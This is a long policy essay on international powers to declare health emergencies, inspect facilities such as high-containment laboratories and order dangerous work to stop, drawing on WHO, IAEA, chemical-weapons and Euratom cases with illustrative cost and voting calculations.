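In 2009 the WHO's emergency declaration was less controversial than its later decision, on 11 June, to move to the top level of a separate scale for influenza pandemics. That decision activated vaccine contracts in several countries. The virus proved milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. The WHO had also kept the names of most Emergency Committee members secret to protect them from pressure, so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to vaccine makers. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly sharply criticised this in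 2010. A review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it too objected to the secrecy. The regulations now require the Director-General to disclose who sat on the committee and what it advised.

Five years later the WHO waited much longer to declare an emergency. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June 2014 that Ebola was out of control in West Africa, and by the time of the declaration in August nearly a thousand people had died. The final toll was about 11,300. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delays unjustifiable. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior officials had worried about angering the affected governments and harming their economies. Their fear of how governments would react seems to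 explain the delay more directly than the criticism over swine flu, though that criticism may have contributed.

The Emergency Committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Some members wanted an intermediate level of alert, which the regulations did not offer. A week later the committee met again and supported a declaration. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in 2021 that the Director-General could have declared the emergency by 22 January. The panel was at least as critical of governments, many of which did little in February even though the WHO had issued the highest alert then available to it.

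Heath traces such failures to a mismatch between expertise and political decision-making. The WHO's claim to authority rests on its experts' knowledge, but deciding that an emergency exists also means judging which risks justify which sacrifices, and scientific training does not settle that. The resulting decision may convince neither scientists nor politicians. One of his remedies is "forced dissent", which would build disagreement into the process so that a committee could not agree too easily.

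A meeting in June 2019 illustrates the mismatch. Ebola had been spreading in eastern Congo for ten months and had just reached Uganda. The committee found an emergency in Congo and the region but not an international one, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. Its acting chair told reporters that there was little to gain and potentially a lot to lose from a declaration, because other countries might close their borders. That concern was reasonable, but the legal definition of an emergency covers only the danger and the need for coordination, not whether a declaration would do more harm than good. The Director-General declared an international emergency a month later.

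A fast declaration doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Six months after the rapid declaration of May 2026, the WHO (2026) had recorded more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight Congolese provinces. The declaration may still have helped, since nobody knows how the epidemic would have gone without it. The larger delay came before anyone had the evidence to declare an emergency. By the time the laboratory confirmed the virus, there were already hundreds of suspected cases in an area of armed conflict.

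### A louder alarm without new powers

In response to COVID-19, governments adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024 that let the Director-General declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above an international health emergency. The emergency must come from a communicable disease and require rapid international action across whole governments. It must also involve, or pose a high risk of, each of the following: wide spread within several countries, overwhelmed health systems, and serious social or economic disruption. The Director-General decides by the same procedure as before, and his recommendations remain non-binding. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing threshold. Such an alert was closer to what divided experts had wanted in January 2020, and it would have suited a suspected laboratory fault much better than a higher emergency level.

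The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in the eleven states that rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of these said that they needed parliamentary approval first and could still accept. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. The US government sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. A year earlier, under the previous president, the State Department had praised the same text for "maintaining full respect for sovereignty of individual states", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. Even modest emergency rules can lose a major state's support after one election.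 Nobody yet knows what legal effect a declared pandemic emergency would have on the eleven states.

The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 uses the same declarations and gives the WHO no power to enforce them. One clause denies the secretariat any authority over national law and policy, including any power to require states to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns. These examples don't mention laboratories, but the clause's general wording would also prevent the secretariat from ordering one to close. States can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish its annex on sharing pathogens, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. In mid-November 2026 they were still negotiating the annex and hoped to put a text before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement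 PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

### The WHO's hold on smallpox research

The WHO does closely supervise one kind of research, work with live variola, the virus that causes smallpox. After the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their stocks of the virus or gave them up. Only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute near Novosibirsk in Russia now officially hold it. Projects at either site that use the live virus need the WHO's approval, which it gives on the advice of an expert committee. WHO teams also inspect safety and security at both laboratories, normally every two years.

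This arrangement is the closest thing in public health to international control of a dangerous experiment, because researchers need permission before they start. But the WHO probably could not stop work that either government was determined to continue. The arrangement rests on resolutions of the World Health Assembly, which carry political weight but do not bind states as a treaty would. The WHO could refuse approval, and its inspectors could report a fault and press for a pause. However, the inspectors have no right to force their way in, and the WHO cannot penalize a laboratory that carries on.

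The Assembly's attempts to have the virus destroyed show that the United States and Russia have the final say. In 1996 it recommended that the two laboratories destroy their stocks by 30 June 1999. Both governments wanted to keep them for research, and shortly before the deadline the Assembly let them do so until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date. The two governments still accept supervision, perhaps because each wants someone to watch the other's laboratory and neither wants a reputation for secret smallpox work. These reasons are much weaker for a government that hosts an ordinary influenza laboratory.

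The system can also supervise only the virus it knows about. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of variola that had been in a Maryland storage room for decades, outside WHO supervision. The US authorities reported the find, and WHO staff watched the vials being destroyed the next year. More worryingly, a Canadian team announced in 2017 that it had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. The team told the WHO's advisers about the work but had not needed their permission.

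### When a halt is worth its cost

The committee of June 2019 weighed costs and benefits informally. A simple version of the calculation says that an official should halt work if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, e is the share of the loss that a halt would avert, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of halting. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability at which a halt is worthwhile: p must exceed C / (e × L).

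Suppose that closing the influenza laboratory for a month costs $20 million in lost animals, wages and delayed research, and that an outbreak caused by a failed filter would cost $10 billion. Closing the laboratory would avert only half of that loss on average, because the virus may already have escaped. Closure is therefore justified if the chance that the filter has failed and the virus will cause an outbreak is at least $20 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.4 per cent (1 in 250). At a 2 per cent chance, closure prevents $100 million of expected losses, five times what it costs.

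All these figures are invented, but the threshold stays low whenever the loss is much larger than the cost. If officials order closures whenever the chance is 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 closures will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if the officials judge every case perfectly. Much of the criticism of the WHO after 2009 was based on how mild the pandemic proved to be. A body with the power to order closures would face that kind of criticism constantly, and fair reviewers would have to judge its officials by what they knew at the time.

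A short pause can be a better choice than a full closure. Suppose the laboratory could stop for two days at a cost of $1 million while an engineer tests the filter, and would incur the remaining $19 million only if the test found a fault. If the test were reliable and the pause protected people as well as a longer closure would, the threshold would drop from 0.4 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Most false alarms would cost $1 million instead of $20 million. This is a strong argument for pairing any halt order with a right of entry, since a pause is much less useful if nobody can inspect the filter.

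The formula works less well for the largest dangers. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, on the scale of a severe pandemic, the threshold would fall to 1 in 250,000, and almost any rumour would justify a closure. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small from maintenance records. Officials would also be tempted to claim that an enormous loss was possible whenever they wanted to act.

C is easy to underestimate, too. It should include the vaccine research that stops along with the dangerous work, the damage false alarms do to the credibility of later warnings, and the consequences for people who report honestly. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa promptly announced a new coronavirus variant, Omicron, and many countries banned flights from the region within days. If laboratories learn that reporting a fault leads to a long closure, some will stop reporting faults, and the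 body with the power to halt work will lose its best source of information.

### How many people should have to agree

The formula assumes that p is already known. In practice, several people would look at the evidence and disagree, so a treaty would have to set how many of them must vote for a halt. Suppose five members vote and their errors are independent. Each votes to halt 5 per cent of the time when there is no danger and 70 per cent of the time when the danger is real.

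If any one member can trigger a halt, the group avoids a false alarm only when all five members do, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The group misses a real danger only if all five miss it, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. If the decision must be unanimous, the chance of detection falls to 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. The last column below gives the avoidable losses from missed dangers plus the cost of all halts, assuming that 2 per cent of cases are real and using the costs of the month-long closure.

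| Votes needed | False alarm when there is no danger | Detection of a real danger | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 22.6% | 99.8% | $5.1 million |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 96.9% | $3.9 million |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 83.7% | $16.7 million |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 52.8% | $47.4 million |
| All five | Under 0.0001% | 16.8% | $83.3 million |

With these costs, letting any two members order a halt works better than requiring a majority vote, because a missed outbreak is so expensive that the extra false alarms are worth accepting. But if a closure cost much more, say $1 billion because the laboratory was close to finishing an important vaccine, requiring three votes would be the cheapest rule. A treaty could reasonably let two members order a short pause and require three for a longer closure.

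Both of these rules also beat a single decision-maker with the same judgement, who would raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time and detect only 70 per cent of real dangers. In the WHO's system, one official decides after hearing a committee, so the system benefits from several opinions only if that official gives them real weight. The Security Council is near the other end of the table, because any of its five permanent members can block a decision. They are more likely to do so out of self-interest than by honest mistake, but either can leave a real danger unanswered.

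These figures are better than any real committee could achieve, because they assume that members make mistakes independently. Five experts who read the same maintenance records are likely to misread them in the same way. Suppose that each member still has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, but that in 4 per cent of harmless cases the records are misleading enough to fool everyone. The chance of a false alarm under majority voting then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Relying on the same evidence can also cause every member to miss a real danger. If the ministry withholds the decisive document in a quarter of the dangerous cases, and nobody can see the danger without it, the committee cannot detect more than 75 per cent of those cases under any voting rule.

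Adding members who read the same file would barely help. Giving members different evidence would be more useful. For instance, one could send an engineer to the building, another could interview the staff, and a third could examine the air-pressure data. Members should also write down their views before they confer, so that the first confident speaker does not sway the rest.

The high rate of false alarms when any one member can act is an instance of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. They consider a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can alone take a step that affects everybody. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do good. The step goes ahead if the person who most overestimates its value decides to take it. The larger the group, the more likely a harmful step becomes,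 even if every member is careful and unselfish. The paper recommends that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, for example by sharing what they know or accepting a majority vote.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason not to let any single country close a foreign laboratory, but it also applies to the laboratories themselves. If ten laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40 per cent. National regulators can reduce that risk only within their own borders. An international body could stop a laboratory that had misjudged the danger, unless its voting rule let a single member block the order.

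## Getting an international team into a facility

An engineer can test the influenza laboratory's exhaust filter only if the inspection team can get in. Several treaties already give international inspectors a way into buildings whose owners might not want them there. Nearly all of these procedures exist to find weapons, and few deal with accidents. But people drafting a shutdown treaty could learn from their deadlines, voting rules and history of refusals.

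### What nuclear inspectors may see

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. Their inspection agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). For a routine inspection, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others. It can make some routine visits without notice.

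Governments probably accept such short notice because inspectors see little beyond the plant's records and "strategic points" agreed beforehand. Inspectors are not allowed to operate equipment or direct the staff, so they could not stop anything themselves. The host can also reject individual inspectors and send its own officials along. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol, which more than 140 states have brought into force. It extends inspectors' access to any place on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there.

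If the agency suspects something outside these limits, it can ask for a special inspection, meaning extra visits or access to extra places. Paragraph 73 of the template allows one when the state's information, including its explanations, is "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult "forthwith", but there is no deadline, and inspectors can enter a new location only if the state agrees. If it refuses, the dispute normally goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to arbitration, where each side has 30 days just to name an arbitrator.

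The Board can decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" to check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, and then call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration has begun. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify where the material is and report this to the Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. These steps do not physically get inspectors into a facility, but a government that refuses them access after the Board's call is breaking its agreement.

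### North Korea refuses

The IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992 at the request of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor's secret work. The first real test of special inspections came a few months later, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) recounts it almost day by day.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May it declared some plutonium, which it said came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. By July the inspectors' samples did not fit that account, because the plutonium and the waste matched neither each other nor the declared history of the reactor fuel. North Korea might therefore have had undeclared plutonium, and the agency could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms. Inspecting two apparent waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre might have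 settled the question. In September officials briefly visited one of them, a military-controlled building that seemed to have one storey. Later information indicated that it also had a lower level, which they had not seen.

North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt from inspection if there was reason to think them relevant.

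On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested access to both sites. On 25 February the Board declared this access essential and urgent and gave North Korea about a month to grant it. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four days later it told the agency it could not receive inspectors. The agency answered that the safeguards agreement remained in force during the treaty's three-month notice period. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

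The Council took another 40 days to adopt Resolution 825. Thirteen members voted for it on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the UN Security Council (1993) voting record. The resolution called on North Korea to comply but set no penalty if it did not.

IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993 but let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its small reactor in a way that prevented the agency from working out the reactor's history. The Board cut off most technical aid in June, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

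North Korea stopped work at Nyongbyon in return for new power reactors, which the United States agreed to arrange in October 1994. The deal froze five nuclear facilities, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Nyongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze. It ended in December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals and ordered the inspectors out. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA was never able to verify the country's 1992 declaration.

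The agency's lawyers and inspectors did about as well as their powers allowed. They found the discrepancy within weeks, and the Board acted quickly by diplomatic standards. The refused inspection arguably helped bring about the freeze, because it turned an argument about samples into a public breach that the US government felt it had to settle. North Korea is an extreme case, and a government that depends on foreign trade and investment might have given way in February. But the procedure would be far too slow for a failed filter, since the virus could be in several countries before the Board's second meeting.

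### Safety visits by invitation

The IAEA's safeguards agreement with a host state gives it no right to demand a safety repair, even if an inspector notices a failing cooling pump. For safety, the agency mostly relies on visits that governments request. Since 1982 it has sent Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of foreign specialists who spend two or three weeks at a power plant, compare it with the agency's standards and make recommendations. The host chooses the plant and the date, and can ignore the advice.

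Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, tried to change this in June 2011, three months after a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. He proposed that states agree to regular reviews of plants the agency would pick at random, covering perhaps one in ten over three years. With about 440 reactors in the world, that meant about fifteen reviews a year, so most operators would have waited decades to be reviewed. Amano argued that they would all still have a reason to prepare, because any of them might be next.

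Governments dropped the random selection from the action plan they approved that September. Instead, they asked each state with nuclear power to "voluntarily host" at least one review in the next three years, at a plant of its choice. Germany and France were among those that had wanted a firmer plan, while the United States, China and India preferred to keep safety a national responsibility.

There was a reasonable case for the weaker version. These reviews depend on candour, and plant staff may say less to visitors they did not invite. A plant's operators might also treat passing an international review as a certificate of safety, and the national regulator might relax. But a government that picks the plant will rarely pick its worst one, and only the proposal's random selection dealt with this.

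### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a much stronger right of entry. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another member state's territory. The host has no right to refuse, whether or not it has declared the site. An annex to the treaty, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable in hours, most of them counted from the team's arrival at an agreed airport or other point of entry.

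| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the boundary drawn by the requesting state, or proposes another that encloses it |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the boundary, where it can watch the exits and sample air and soil |
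| By hour 108 | The host gives the team access inside |
| Up to 84 hours after access | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to an extension |

A host state that uses all the time it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors outside for five days after it learns of the request. The limit is much shorter for most sites that the state has already declared to the OPCW. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arrival and get in after a briefing of no more than three hours. This is a strong argument for requiring states to register their high-containment laboratories before anything goes wrong.

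The team may photograph and log traffic leaving the site and inspect some vehicles, but it may not search people or private cars. Someone could therefore leave with a vial of virus or a drive holding an AI model in a pocket, though the limit matters little for something as large as a tank of precursor chemicals. The monitoring also must not "unreasonably hamper or delay the normal operation of the facility", so the work that caused the alarm can continue while inspectors monitor the exits.

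Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit what the team's sample analysis can reveal, or let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings of their choice. It may also take account of constitutional limits on searches. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is innocent. Managed access would suit the influenza laboratory well, because an engineer can test an exhaust filter without reading the company's research notes. But inspectors at a data centre need the computers switched on to find out what an AI system is doing, so the same rules would work badly there.

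### Who has to vote

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. If the Council later decides that a state abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether that state should pay some of the cost.

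The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. A member that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection, but the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve it within 96 hours. If half of each treaty's council opposed an inspection, a quarter supported it and a quarter abstained, the chemical inspection would proceed but the nuclear one would not. Members who want to avoid offending anyone tend to abstain, so the default may matter more than the exact majority required.

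The test-ban rule changes once inspectors are on site. They send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. Nobody has been able to use these rules, because the treaty still lacks ratifications it needs to enter into force, including those of the United States and China.

### The right that nobody has used

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There were suspected violations during that period. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines what a first request might look like after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people in April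 2018.

The OPCW's explanation is that threats have changed since the treaty was drafted and that members have preferred to arrange missions case by case, as in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere. The victim's country invited several of these missions. Britain, for instance, asked for help after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, so the team did not have to force entry.

Other explanations concern the risks to the accuser. It has to give its reasons, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the accused state uses its five days to clean up, the inspectors may find nothing, which will make it look innocent. The accused state may also retaliate by demanding to see one of the accuser's own sensitive sites. Even the strongest supporters of inspection have worried about this, and the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection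 on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain.

Asking questions is safer, and states have done that instead. In October 2021, 45 of them questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to the European Union (2022), which urged Russia to give substantive answers. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Five European governments tested samples taken from him and found epibatidine, a lethal toxin, according to France (2026). In March 2026 they used a formal procedure that gave Russia ten days to explain. According to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), Russia replied in eight days, and France wrote to the Executive Council about the matter again in May. An inspection of the prison two years after the death would probably have found little.

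The right to request an inspection may be a deterrent even though no one has used it, since a government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors might visit. The absence of requests doesn't show whether the right deters anyone, because it is consistent with both an effective deterrent and a right that no one takes seriously anymore.

Long disuse has also left practical gaps. The OPCW reported in 2025 that 51 of its 193 members had not named a point of entry, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies its teams could use. One in ten had supplied no usable information about visas for inspectors, and a week's wait for visas would defeat the purpose of a 12-hour warning.

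### Going in first and asking the court afterwards

Article 81 of Euratom's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets a faster rule. The European Commission consults a member state only before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector has access "at all times" to the places, data and people involved with nuclear material, as far as the inspection requires. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order, and the President must decide within three days.

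If there is "danger in delay", the Commission can issue the order itself and submit it to the President for approval afterwards. National authorities must then get the inspectors in. A company that refuses them entry is therefore defying its own country's police, and the Commission can impose sanctions on it directly.

This is the best existing design for an emergency. The team does not have to wait three days for a judge, but the Commission knows that a judge will soon read its reasons. Under such a rule, an engineer could test the influenza laboratory's filter on the day the records arrived. Some proposals for AI aim for similar speed, and one draft agreement would require access within 24 hours.

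Article 81, however, lets inspectors enter only to check that nuclear material is where its users declared it to be, not to check whether a plant is safe. The rules also exclude material that a state is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment. Like the EU's other powers, they depend on governments obeying a shared court. If a government told its police not to help inspectors enter, the Commission could only go back to the court.

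### Making a refusal expensive

A government faces almost no consequences for refusing inspectors who need its agreement on the day. A state that never invites a safety review breaks no rule, and most people will not notice. Refusing a special inspection is a breach, but North Korea's case showed that the consequences depend on what the Security Council can agree to. The host cannot lawfully refuse a challenge inspection, but requesting one carries so much political risk for the accusing government that none has done so. A shutdown treaty could avoid this by letting the international body's own staff start an inspection, as the IAEA and the Commission can, so that no single government has to make the accusation.

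The treaty could also treat a refusal as evidence. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the laboratory is dangerous, that dangerous laboratories refuse entry 60 per cent of the time, and that safe ones refuse 10 per cent of the time because they fear for their secrets. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after a refusal is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 11 per cent.

If good managed-access rules reassured most of the safe laboratories, and only 2 per cent of them refused, the same calculation would give 38 per cent. These figures are invented, but besides placating companies, protecting secrets clearly makes a refusal much more suspicious, because it removes the innocent reasons for refusing.

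The halt order could then follow automatically if the team was not inside within a day. A company that had to choose between a two-day pause with an inspection and a month's closure without one would usually let the team in. The threat would work only if the national regulator was prepared to carry out the closure, and a government running the laboratory for its own military would have far less reason to cooperate.

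## International bodies that can order work to stop

Inspectors who find a safety fault still need someone with the power to stop the work. A few international bodies already have that power in narrow fields. The International Seabed Authority can suspend deep-sea mining, the European Commission can put a nuclear company under outside administration, and two international courts have ordered Japan to halt or limit research programmes at sea. Governments and companies that had accepted a body's authority in advance mostly obeyed it, although Japan later got around one of the orders.

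### Emergency orders on the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, known as the Area. Article 162(2)(w) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets its Council, a group of 36 member states, issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to suspend or adjust operations. This is probably the clearest power to halt work that any international body has. No state has sovereignty over the Area, so the Authority doesn't need a government's permission to enter.

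The International Seabed Authority's rules on exploring for polymetallic nodules (lumps of metal-rich rock) set out the procedure for emergencies. A company must promptly report any incident that threatens serious harm. The Secretary-General then takes temporary measures for up to 90 days or until the Council decides what to do. If the company disobeys a Council order, the Council must deal with the danger itself or arrange for others to do so. Before a company tests its collecting equipment, it must guarantee that it has the money and skill to comply with an emergency order. If it gives no guarantee, the state that sponsors it must obtain one or help the Authority to act.

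The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, an order needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority within any of several interest groups can block it. One group consists of four states with large investments in seabed mining, so three governments could block an order against a mining company. Under the 1982 text of the convention, an order would have lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. States dropped that rule in 1994, before the Authority opened.

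The Council appears never to have issued an emergency order. Companies working under the Authority's contracts have so far only explored for minerals and tested equipment. The Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) shows that in June 2026 states were still revising the rules for commercial mining.

The Secretary-General has used the temporary power against protesters rather than a mining company. In November 2023, the exploration company Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) was studying the effects of an earlier equipment test in the Pacific. Greenpeace activists paddled kayaks around its ship, the MV Coco, and on 25 November some of them climbed aboard. NORI complained to the Authority that day and sent photographs and video the next day. The Secretary-General, Michael Lodge, asked Greenpeace for its account and issued his measures late on 27 November, less than two and a half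 days after NORI's first letter.

In the Authority's *Immediate measures issued by the Secretary-General on 27 November 2023* (2023), Lodge called on all other boats to stay at least 500 metres from the Coco and called on the people who had boarded it to stop interfering. He also asked the Netherlands, whose flag the Greenpeace ship flew, to consider taking action. Greenpeace replied the next day that the measures were void. On 30 November a Dutch court ordered the activists off the Coco but refused to impose the 500-metre distance. Greenpeace reported that the judge called the distance Lodge had set "not an enforceable measure". The activists left the ship, but according to NORI they kept blocking its equipment from the water until 4 December.

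Lodge acted on NORI's recordings without a full investigation, arguing that an emergency leaves no time for one. That was reasonable, but his case that the emergency power applied at all was weaker. The rules cover incidents "resulting from or caused by a contractor's activities" that threaten serious harm to the marine environment. The Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024) records Lodge's argument that boats ignoring safety warnings could lead to a collision, which could harm the sea. Greenpeace (2024) answered that two four-metre inflatable kayaks could pose no such threat. The Dutch government also thought the events fell outside the rule, according to the Authority's *Second Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024). Greenpeace and the Dutch government seem to have the better reading,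 since the danger came mainly from the protest and not from NORI's own work.

Lodge later told the Council that he had not meant to impose "orders" on anyone, but insisted that the rules set no limit on the legal effect of such measures (the Authority's *Incidents in the NORI-D contract area of the Clarion Clipperton Zone*, 2024). 112 days had passed by the time the Council met on 18 March 2024, so the 90-day limit would have ended the measures even if the protest had continued.

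A mining company would have much more reason to obey than Greenpeace did, because it holds its exploration rights under a contract with the Authority. It can also challenge the Authority before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. NORI and a sister company did so in 2026, after the Authority began an inquiry into whether they were breaking their obligations. The companies argued that they did not know what case they had to answer (Hong, 2026, *Before Exploitation Begins*). In July the judges refused to suspend the inquiry but told the Authority to explain its procedure and its questions. They held that they could not replace the Authority's judgement with their own, but could check whether it had acted fairly. This approach would also suit a court reviewing an order to halt research, because the judges could require reasons and a hearing without deciding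 for themselves how dangerous the laboratory was.

### A nuclear company under administration

Euratom can punish a nuclear company directly. Article 83 of its treaty gives the European Commission four possible sanctions, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. a warning
2. an end to any financial aid, technical help or similar benefits
3. administration of the company for up to four months by a person or board that the Commission and the national government choose together
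4. the withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material

The fourth sanction comes closest to a halt order, since a fuel factory cannot work without uranium. Its legal basis is unusual because, under the treaty, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states, apart from material for defence, and companies only have the right to use them. Europe adopted a small part of the ownership idea that failed at the United Nations in 1946.

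The Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which ran a fuel factory with about 200 employees at Lingen in north-western Germany. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how, on 8 May, workers left a pallet holding about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium outside, next to a storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three days later another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed that the containers were empty because of where they stood, and relabelled them as empty. The containers went by lorry to Luxembourg and then by cargo plane to Seattle. The company learned of the mistake only when its American parent ran a routine radiation check on 15 May, and it told the Commission the next day.

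Nobody was in danger, and the Commission accepted that the export was accidental, but it judged the infringements too serious for a warning. The company had broken rules that are essential to tracking nuclear material, and it had not noticed that some was missing. On 1 August, 77 days after the company's report, the Commission put the company under administration for four months. The administrators could enter every office, read every document and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff. However, they could use these powers only to fix the company's system for tracking nuclear material, so the factory kept running.

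The administrators started on 21 August, after Germany had agreed to their appointment in a letter that the European Commission (1990) cites. A government that wanted to protect a company could delay this sanction by rejecting every proposed administrator. The company could delay it too, because an appeal suspends an Article 83 sanction until the judges decide otherwise. Advanced Nuclear Fuels appealed on 6 October, and the judges did not order immediate enforcement until 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end. The wait seems to have mattered little, because the company told the court that it did not object to the administrators staying for the full four months, according to the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990).

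The company still wanted the judges to annul the decision. It argued that the Commission could punish only an ongoing infringement. It also argued that the sanction was out of proportion to the mistake, because it had handled more than 350 uranium deliveries since 1979 without an error of this kind and the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. The judges rejected the challenge in January 1993, more than two years after the administrators had left.

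Outside administration would be better than closure for some faults at the influenza laboratory. Staff who know how to keep the animals safe and the air flowing inwards would stay at work, but they would take instructions from someone with no stake in the experiment. However, it would be a serious flaw in an emergency if an appeal automatically suspended the order. The Lingen case involved no urgent danger, and the company co-operated.

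### What counts as urgent

A state that thinks a neighbour's project is harming the sea can take the dispute to arbitration, but appointing the arbitrators takes time. In the meantime, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court of 21 judges in Hamburg, can order provisional measures, which bind both sides. Ireland's *Request* (2001), from a dispute with the United Kingdom, sets out three conditions for such an order. The measures must protect the applicant's rights or prevent serious harm to the marine environment, the future arbitrators must appear to have jurisdiction, and the situation must be urgent. Two cases show how much the tribunal's decision depends on urgency.

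The first concerned southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish that Australia, Japan and New Zealand caught under agreed national quotas. In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its quota. It argued that the extra catch would show how well the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand feared that it would damage an already badly depleted stock, and on 30 July 1999 they asked the tribunal to stop the programme.

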